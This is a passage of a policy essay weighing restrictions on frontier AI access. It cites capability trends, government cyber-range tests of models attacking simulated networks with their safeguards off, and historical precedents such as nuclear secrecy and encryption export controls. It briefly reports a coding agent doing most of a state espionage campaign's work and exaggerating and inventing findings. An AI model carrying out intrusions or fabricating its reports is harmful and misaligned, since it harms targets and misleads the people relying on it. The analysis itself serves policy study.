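Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Under their proposals, developers would report their test results and security measures to a federal agency and publish the less sensitive parts. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even if their company has broken no law. Governments would pay for more testing of models, hire far more experts, and perhaps keep a reserve of specialists from private companies for emergencies. They would also help developers guard their model weights, because a government can't control a model once foreign spies have stolen it.

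The essay's main objection to early restriction is that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would therefore let agencies update such definitions. They would also use rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs.

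They add that regulation is hard to undo, which extends Collingridge's point to the restrictions themselves. A government that restricts a technology early does so when it knows least about it, and may find the restriction hard to reverse later.

Their case has weak points. They prefer to presume that new technologies are beneficial because most have been in the long run, but they admit that this is almost as rough a guide as the precautionary principle. This presumption also assumes that AI resembles earlier technologies, which believers in the novelty argument deny. And they want governments to spend almost without limit on preparation, on the grounds that even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost. That is close to the reasoning they resist when others use a small chance of catastrophe to justify a ban. Spending is easier to reverse than a ban, but the money could also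 have gone to other things, such as replacing old hospital software.

The more serious problem is that the essay offers little guidance on what a government should do about a dangerous model during the years it spends preparing. Less than eight weeks after the essay appeared, the US government closed two of Anthropic's models to foreign nationals. Winter and Bullock had warned that an unprepared government might act suddenly and too harshly, but they didn't rule out restriction. They noted that a developer with secure weights can delay a release when a model turns out to have dangerous abilities, and that releasing a model like Mythos to the public without warning might have caused significant harm.

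Critics worry that officials with more power to regulate will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise these officials, and they deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list. But better knowledge can itself make restriction more worthwhile. In the example of a technology with a 5% chance of being dangerous, if the government has a 40% chance of discovering the truth, waiting is worth 3.8 and immediate release is worth 5, so it should allow the release. If better staff and tests raise that chance to 60%, waiting is worth 5.7, which is more than immediate release.

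## What the pace of progress can and cannot justify

The trajectory argument for restricting access now comes from the worry that AI may advance while a government waits to learn more. There is strong evidence that AI's abilities are growing fast. But the argument also assumes that this growth will lead to harm and that restricting today's models would reduce that harm, and the evidence for both assumptions is much weaker.

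### Measuring the pace

The evaluation group METR times people on a large set of tasks, many of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the model has about a 50% chance of completing. METR first estimated that this horizon doubled every 7 months. According to the commentary *METR Time Horizons*, it doubled about every 3.5 months for more recent models. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the earlier rate.

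In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse when a task called for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. A likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct results, which is easiest when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Extending the trend in coding to every kind of work would therefore be a mistake. The trend is probably a better guide to hacking, where success is also easy to check because an attack either gets into a system or doesn't.

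That month OpenAI also published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the developer trains it further to be a useful assistant. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the figures for METR, found that loss, expressed as a logarithm, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models' uncertainty about the next piece of text was shrinking by about 2% a year and is now shrinking by about 14%.

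The steeper line covers less than a year at one company. LessWrong user gw (2026) offered a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so two years of ordinary research and unused computing power took effect at once. In that case the jump is a one-time recovery. gw called this the hypothesis to beat rather than an established fact. The jump also hasn't appeared in two broader measures of capability, the ECI and MCI, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In December, METR researchers hypothesized that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

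Even without the jump, progress has probably sped up. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results and checked which best predicted results it had left out. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by models that reason through a problem before answering. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't check that estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

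### Hacking tests from March to December 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations defend their networks, published figures in March on how far public models got in a simulated attack on a company. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises them. Over eighteen months, the best models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and the number of steps they completed rose nearly sixfold. An attempt cost about £65. No public model completed the whole attack, and the models' activity was noisy and fairly easy to detect.

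A sixfold rise in eighteen months means doubling about every seven months. The number of steps can't keep doubling, though, because the simulated attack has an end, and models reached the end of a similar one within weeks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs several cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack without help. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's April report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

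*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI published results in May for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also got through Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. AISI had deliberately left a weak path for models to find in its earlier ranges, but it left none in Zero Energy, a better-defended network that came later. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the network every time they completed a run.

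| Reported | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
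| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and had expected it to stay difficult for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

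However, AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test, as it did with American closed models in a joint assessment with US officials in July. Testers do this to find the most a model can do, so the scores apply to a model used by a thief, an approved user or someone who has got past the filters. This is the right test for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, but it is a much weaker guide to the risk from a model that the public can use only with its safeguards on.

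The simulation also differed from a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching and responding, and that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than this network required.

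Some abilities are growing much faster than others. Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The average success rate at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra, but the rate at evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. A forecast that treats hacking as one ability would miss this difference, which matters a great deal to a company with a good security team.

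### What a slow rule costs

The best argument for acting on a forecast is that rules take time to make. If an ability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) during a delay of *T* months. If a law takes 24 months to pass and enforce, an ability that doubles every 4 months grows 64-fold in that time, and one that doubles every 7 months grows about 11-fold.

AISI separately estimated the doubling time for hacking at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump.

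| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 1.7-fold | 8-fold |
| 7 months | METR's original estimate | 1.8-fold | 11-fold |
| 4.7 months | AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 2.4-fold | 34-fold |
| 4 months | METR's trend as Newsroom America gives it | 2.8-fold | 64-fold |
| 3.5 months | METR's trend for recent models | 3.3-fold | 116-fold |

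These figures measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, and a model that can do tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous. But they do show why a faster procedure is so valuable. If task length doubles every 4 months, it grows about threefold in the time a government takes to act if its procedure lasts 6 months, and 64-fold if it lasts 24.

The same calculation can be used to estimate how long a government has to pass a rule. Suppose that models can now do hacking work that takes an expert 20 hours, and that a government wants a rule in force before they can do work that takes 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. That would take three doublings, or 24 months at AISI's first rate, so a legislature that needs two years and starts today would finish just in time. At AISI's second rate it would take about 14 months, and the law would be about ten months late. At METR's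 fastest rate the law would be more than a year late.

This is a strong argument for starting to write the rule today, but it does little to justify keeping the model that can do 20 hours of work from the public, since withholding it would not delay its successor.

The example also shows how much depends on the forecast. AISI's two estimates were only three months apart, yet they imply 8-fold and 34-fold growth over two years. A forecast could also be too high. *METR Time Horizons* included a scenario in which the doubling time returned to 7 months by the end of 2026. In that case, a government that had restricted models because it expected 116-fold growth would have done so far too early.

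### High scores and practical use

Even an accurate forecast of a model's test scores may poorly predict what people can do with it. Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case because many people tested it and argued about the results. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) brought together the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw in software from writing an attack that exploits it, two skills that people had often confused in the debate.

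Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test the ability to write attacks, and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. People who thought the two models roughly equal were often comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or using tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. A government that had timed a rule by the trend would have seen this level of capability arrive about half a year earlier than expected.

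The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It is unclear how much of this increase was due to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had also given its partners up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for such a large search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already searched it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

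Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was excellent at finding flaws, but that its predecessors had been very good too. Its practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which saves people time. Epoch AI rejected the claim that this was mere hype, and expected that wide access to such abilities would force companies to patch much faster. That reading seems fair, and it implies that the jump was real but narrower than the raw count of flaws suggests.

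Similar caution applies to programming. According to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. Passing showed that the code worked in the tests, but a maintainer also has to want it in the project.

### From ability to harm

Someone with a capable model may still fail to do any damage. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial is better evidence about misuse than a written exam because it includes handling materials and equipment, where novices are most likely to go wrong.

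The trial does not rule out that the models helped a little, since a study of 153 people can miss a modest effect. Its results are also becoming outdated quickly. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4 to 7 months, it has grown between 6-fold and 23-fold in the 18 months since mid-2025. AI's usefulness in a laboratory may not have grown nearly as much, but newer models may differ from those tested, and only another trial can settle whether they do. Anyone who cites Hong and colleagues as reassurance about a model released in late 2026 is also forecasting that nothing important has changed.

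Hackers don't need laboratory skills, so a new ability might lead to harm sooner, but for several months it apparently did not. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, the NCSC was predicting an unprecedented rise in incidents, though experts still saw no matching increase in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

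Three weeks later, however, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). People who had expected the trend to end in harm were right about the harm. But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked, and many relied on cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access. AI had made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper. Withholding the strongest model of the day would probably have stopped few of them.

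Developers' restrictions on the strongest models may explain why those models caused no wave of more sophisticated attacks. But criminals may also have had no need for such models or been slow to adopt them, and the record since April isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Harm can also come earlier than the tests suggest. In September 2025, half a year before the NCSC reported that no public model could finish its simulated attack, a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Anthropic's coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that the group broke into a few of its targets. People made the key decisions and checked the results, because the agent exaggerated and invented findings. A government that waited to act until a model could complete an attack alone would have missed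 this campaign, because people did the work the agent could not.

### Restricting today's model or preparing a threshold

Most forecasts about AI concern models that do not exist yet. Such a forecast is a poor reason to restrict a current model that has passed its tests. The restriction would disadvantage the current model's users immediately, while the danger would come from a later model, which a developer could restrict based on evidence about that model. It would also deprive defenders of a tool during the months when they need to prepare. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's immediate advice to organisations was to reassess their resilience.

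Open weights are a partial exception, because the relevant forecast can be about the model itself. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the test's limit on how much text it could process. Such a model can become more dangerous after release, as computing gets cheaper and people build better tools around it. Nobody can recall published weights, so there is good reason to leave a wider safety margin before publishing them than before opening a service.

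A government can pass a rule now that takes effect only when a future model reaches a stated level of ability. The slow work of legislating is then done in advance, and weaker models are unaffected. Nobody has to predict when a model will reach that level, because the rule takes effect sooner if progress speeds up and never if progress stalls first.

The threshold has to allow for growth in ability between tests. If officials test the leading models every 6 months and the ability doubles every 4, it can grow 2.8-fold before the next test, so they would have to set the threshold at about a third of the level they consider dangerous. Testing every 3 months would let them set it at about 60% of that level, which would restrict fewer harmless models.

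Officials also need to choose a measure that gives some warning. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, and then GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, so a rule based on complete attacks would have gone straight from no concern to maximum concern. Counting partial progress gives earlier warning. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged half the steps before any model completed them all. Even so, a good test can become useless within months, so officials would need to keep building harder ones.

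OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each AI company could adopt the same limits on its own and commit not to cross one until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss figures, but warned that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. One is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they hack. Loss may be a reasonable warning sign for the pace of development, but a rule about who may use a model should depend on tests of what that model can do.

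Supporters of earlier restriction can reply that a threshold rule might not be ready in time, or that testers might miss the ability it is meant to catch. Both are real risks when one generation of models can fail a test that the next passes every time. They justify withholding each new frontier model until testers have finished evaluating it, even if its predecessor was harmless. But the possibility that a model's successor may be more dangerous does not justify keeping that model closed after testing ends.

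## What happened when access to earlier technologies was restricted

Supporters of restricting access to advanced AI point to nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have, more than eighty years after the first test. Opponents point to encryption software, which spread around the world although the US government treated it as a munition. Four cases that get less attention help explain why some restrictions lasted and others didn't: bomb-making instructions, satellite navigation, Cold War trade controls and early genetic engineering.

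### Nuclear technology

Physicists restricted nuclear research before any government did. The Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* traces this to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who feared that Germany would build a bomb. From February 1939 he urged colleagues not to publish results on splitting uranium. He failed at first, partly because he couldn't reach agreement with the French team, but in June 1940 American scientists set up a committee to review such papers before publication. Withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates, so their authors would still get credit.

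One of these papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists wrongly judged from their measurements that it would not, so they relied on heavy water and never got enough of it for their key experiments. If they had seen the American result, they might have noticed the mistake. But a Soviet physicist saw how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing, and concluded that the work had become secret.

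After the war, the U.S. Congress put atomic energy under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The preamble to the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* includes a version of the novelty argument, describing atomic energy as "a field in which unknown factors are involved". Congress had little need for that argument, because atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the year before.

The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country and nearly every plant that could make it. Researchers could have small amounts, but never enough for a bomb. Anyone who passed on secret atomic data to injure the United States could be executed. Congress also banned sharing information on industrial uses with other countries. The ban had no end date and was to last until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. In 1954 Congress passed a new law that allowed more cooperation with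 allies without waiting for such safeguards.

The United States did not keep its atomic secrets for long. Soviet spies had already copied much of the wartime work, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the American bomb, lost access under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the United States agreed to share nuclear information with it again in 1958. The act's secrecy provisions are still in force, although a 1969 amendment removed the death penalty for violating them (GovInfo). In 1979 officials used the provisions to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from public sources. They dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information.

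The material for a nuclear bomb was much easier to control than the knowledge of how to build one. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon typically needs about 90%. Enriching uranium that far takes a large plant full of specialised machines, which is expensive to build and hard to hide.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, relies on this bottleneck. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. The IAEA, which does the checking, reports that it carried out more than 3,000 inspections in 2020. Until 1991 its inspectors looked mainly at material and sites that governments had declared, and they missed secret work in Iraq and North Korea.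 The agency then drew up a stronger agreement that makes undeclared work easier to detect, and 138 treaty members had brought it into force by late 2021.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). Nine countries have them today, though Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* adds that about two dozen others keep some capacity to build them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason the number is lower than he feared. Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, and many countries felt safe enough under American or Soviet protection. Military or diplomatic pressure also led Iraq, Libya and Syria to stop their programmes, according to Brookings' *Will Putin's invasion spur nuclear proliferation?*

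The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to restrict access to nuclear weapons until the late 1960s. In 1946 the United States had proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activity. That plan failed, while the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports one explanation: the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to lock in the American lead, but by the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

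The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) originally had a term of 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. It remains in force, though they have found it harder to agree since then. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the review conference of May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022.

### Encryption

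Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War the US government put strong encryption on its list of munitions and required a licence to export it. Officials feared that foreign enemies would gain secure communications and that the police would lose the ability to tap criminals' calls.

US export rules forced companies to weaken the encryption in products they sold abroad. For much of the 1990s, they could easily export only software with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possibilities. In January 1997, a graduate student using about 250 linked computers found one such key in three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a search for a 128-bit key, the length common in American products, would have taken him about 300 trillion trillion times as long.

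The controls were poor at stopping anyone determined to get strong encryption. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had broken the arms export law, then closed the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters printed PGP's code as a book, because the rules did not cover books, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Kapoor and Narayanan recall in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that protesters wore a T-shirt printed with the code for another encryption method.

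In 1993 the US government tried a compromise called key escrow. Telephones would contain a strong encryption device called the Clipper chip, and two agencies would each hold half of its key. Police could get both halves with legal authorisation. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the strong encryption and defeat the escrow by guessing a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. Few people bought the phones, and foreign customers had little reason to want a product whose keys American officials held.

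The courts also put pressure on the government to relax its encryption controls. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because the government required a licence before he could publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled that computer code was speech protected by the Constitution, and two of the three judges on an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, but the government lifted most of the controls in January 2000, before the court had ruled. Businesses had lobbied hard for the change because online shopping and banking depended on strong encryption.

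Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the controls failed, since knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and free software, but this is true only for spies, criminals and anyone else willing to download PGP. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, and for several years users outside North America got the weak version, so the controls were most effective against people with the least reason to hide. The damage also lasted, as researchers found in 2015 that attackers could still make many websites and browsers use the old export-grade keys.

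### Bomb-making instructions

After a truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill on bomb-making instructions. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any such instructions on the internet. The Justice Department reported in 1997 that anyone could find detailed instructions in bookshops and libraries as well as online. The law that Congress passed in 1999 applies only to people who spread instructions intending or knowing that someone will use them for a crime.

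The broad restriction therefore never took effect, and the instructions remained easy to find. Some attackers have used them, including the brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, apparently with the help of an al-Qaeda magazine. European governments have since focused on the ingredients, and the European Union has limited public sales of several chemicals used in explosives since 2014. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend a similar approach for biological weapons.

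### Satellite navigation

From 1990, the US military degraded the GPS signal that civilians received so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. Civilian receivers could be wrong by up to 100 metres. The military could easily enforce this because it owned every GPS satellite.

Even so, parts of the US government found the restriction inconvenient. In the 1991 Gulf War the military had too few of its own receivers, so it gave many soldiers civilian ones and switched the degradation off. The Coast Guard then built radio stations at precisely known positions, which measured the error in the GPS reading and broadcast corrections to nearby ships. In 1996 President Clinton promised to end the degradation within ten years, and he did so in May 2000.

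Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United States kept the ability to deny access to GPS in a crisis, and argue that this was enough to make others build their own systems. China now has BeiDou, European countries have Galileo, and Russia has restored its older GLONASS network. Together the three projects have cost tens of billions of dollars. Russia and China would probably have wanted independent systems for their armed forces anyway. Galileo is better evidence for their argument because most of the countries that paid for it were American allies.

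### Cold War export controls

In 1949 the United States and several allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It grew to 17 members, which agreed unanimously on what to restrict. COCOM had no treaty, and each government enforced the rules under its own laws.

Computers were an important target of export controls. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) mentions American controls from the 1970s on high-performance machines for the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers copied IBM's mainframes instead, but they had to manufacture every part, and their versions appeared years after the originals. In the early 1980s, a Japanese firm and a Norwegian one also broke the rules by secretly selling the Soviet navy equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

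COCOM lasted until 1994, by which time the Soviet Union had collapsed and the members no longer had a common enemy. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and lets each government decide what to export. COCOM probably slowed Soviet computing, but it is hard to say by how much, because the planned economy was bad at innovation even in areas without export restrictions.

### Recombinant DNA

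In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories worldwide to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would insert DNA from animal viruses. Their reason was close to the novelty argument, since the size of the risk was unknown and nobody had been harmed. The scientists had no legal power to enforce the request, but laboratories apparently complied.

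The letter also called for an international meeting. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned these precautions into rules in 1976. It relaxed the rules from 1979, as evidence accumulated that the common laboratory bacteria were safe, and within a few years most experiments were exempt.

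The moratorium is a good example of a delay with a purpose, because it gave scientists time to design safer experiments from which they could learn whether the riskier ones were really dangerous. It also had advantages that are hard to reproduce. There were few laboratories, they depended largely on the same funders, and no industry yet had products to sell. Because the moratorium stopped research, it is a closer precedent for pausing AI development than for limiting who may use a finished model.

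### What made restrictions last

| Case | Physical bottleneck | Cost of copying | Suppliers | Agreement among them | Planned end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons under the NPT | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Very high | Few | Broad, with a few holdouts | After 25 years, until members removed it | Nine nuclear states after 56 years |
| Strong encryption | None | Almost nothing | Many | Partial | None | Mostly lifted in 2000 |
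| Bomb-making instructions | None for the text | Almost nothing | Countless | None | None | Broad ban never passed |
| Accurate civilian GPS | Satellites | Billions of dollars | One dominant | None | Promised in 1996 | Ended in 2000; rivals built their own |
| Cold War technology | Machines and factories | High | Several allied countries | Unanimous, with some cheating | None | Lasted about 45 years |
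| Recombinant DNA | Weak; mostly skill | Low for a trained laboratory | Few laboratories | Almost complete | A conference | Replaced after seven months |

The two restrictions that lasted for decades combined a physical bottleneck with agreement among suppliers. Encryption had no physical bottleneck and only partial agreement. GPS had a strong bottleneck, but the other major powers could afford their own satellites and had not agreed to go without them. The biologists' moratorium relied almost entirely on agreement. It held for seven months, but might not have held once companies saw that they could profit from the technique.

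A planned end may make people more willing to accept a restriction. Biologists could put an experiment aside more easily knowing that a meeting would soon decide its future, and several countries might never have joined the NPT if it had been permanent from the start. But a planned end doesn't seem to make a restriction last longer, since COCOM had none and lasted 45 years.

These conclusions are tentative because there are only six cases, and five features could combine in 32 ways even if each were simply present or absent. Someone could reasonably argue that the decisive factor was how much the restricted people wanted the technology. Few governments would get much everyday use out of a nuclear weapon, whereas almost every business needed encryption.

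### Which features frontier models share

| Feature | Training compute | Closed services | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Advanced chips and electricity | The developer's servers | Only the hardware to run the largest models |
| Cost of copying | High, but falling for any fixed ability | High, unless someone steals the weights | Almost nothing |
| Suppliers | A few makers of advanced chips | A few companies, mostly American | Many, with Chinese companies in the lead |
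| Agreement among them | Partial among US allies, none with China | Informal and partial | None |
| Planned end | None | Rare | None that matters, since nobody can recall them |

Training compute, the computing power used to build a model, looks most like nuclear material. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. Governments can count chips and watch large data centres, but smugglers do get around the controls. By December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also argues that Chinese companies could in time match the firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States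 that dominate the supply chain.

The bigger difference from uranium, as Toner pointed out, is that the amount of computing needed for a given ability keeps shrinking. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve it about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that takes 16,000 chips today would take 2,000 in two years and 250 in four, even if the chips did not improve.

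A closed AI service is more like GPS, because one operator runs it and can degrade it for some users or switch it off. This makes restrictions easy to enforce, but it also gives everyone else a reason to find a substitute, and the June 2026 directive strengthened that reason. Substitutes may come faster than Galileo did, because a foreign customer can already download a model that is nearly as good. Unlike a satellite constellation, a model can also be stolen by copying its weights.

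Downloadable weights resemble encryption software and bomb-making instructions. According to Gomes, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and ordinary computers can run compressed versions of some of them. The largest models fit the comparison less well. PGP ran on any home computer, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, about 90 times what a typical laptop has. Such a model is easy to copy, but running it takes expensive hardware, so governments could still ask companies that rent out computing power to check their customers. Such checks would inconvenience a lone criminal much more than a foreign state, and they would matter less as smaller models caught up.

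The nuclear precedent is therefore most useful for deciding who may train frontier models, and least useful once a developer has published the weights. It is misleading to cite nuclear treaties in favour of banning open-weight models, and equally misleading to conclude from the history of encryption that chip controls must fail.

### How far to trust the comparisons

Researchers often criticise the nuclear analogy. Common objections in Hatz's review are that AI is software, that it progresses much faster than nuclear technology did, that private companies lead it, and that governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Comparing chips to uranium also has limits, since chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect. Nothing in nuclear history corresponds to publishing a trained model.

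Hatz nevertheless defends the analogy, because much of the research uses it for purposes other than copying nuclear policy. Some researchers borrow ideas such as deterrence. Others look for mistakes to avoid, or use the Baruch Plan to argue that governments can at least discuss radical proposals. Hatz adds that discovering a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. That is fair, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to fault, since similarities and differences both count in its favour. The review also covered only works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, so it was likely to find that researchers consider the analogy useful.

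*The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) groups advanced AI with information technologies such as the internet and automation. Governments made binding treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but Dumbacher finds at best informal cooperation on information technologies. That finding is slightly overstated, because international rules on the use of radio frequencies are binding under treaty. Countries mostly follow those rules because interference would spoil everyone's signals. AI restrictions rarely come with the same incentive to comply, since a country may gain by ignoring them.

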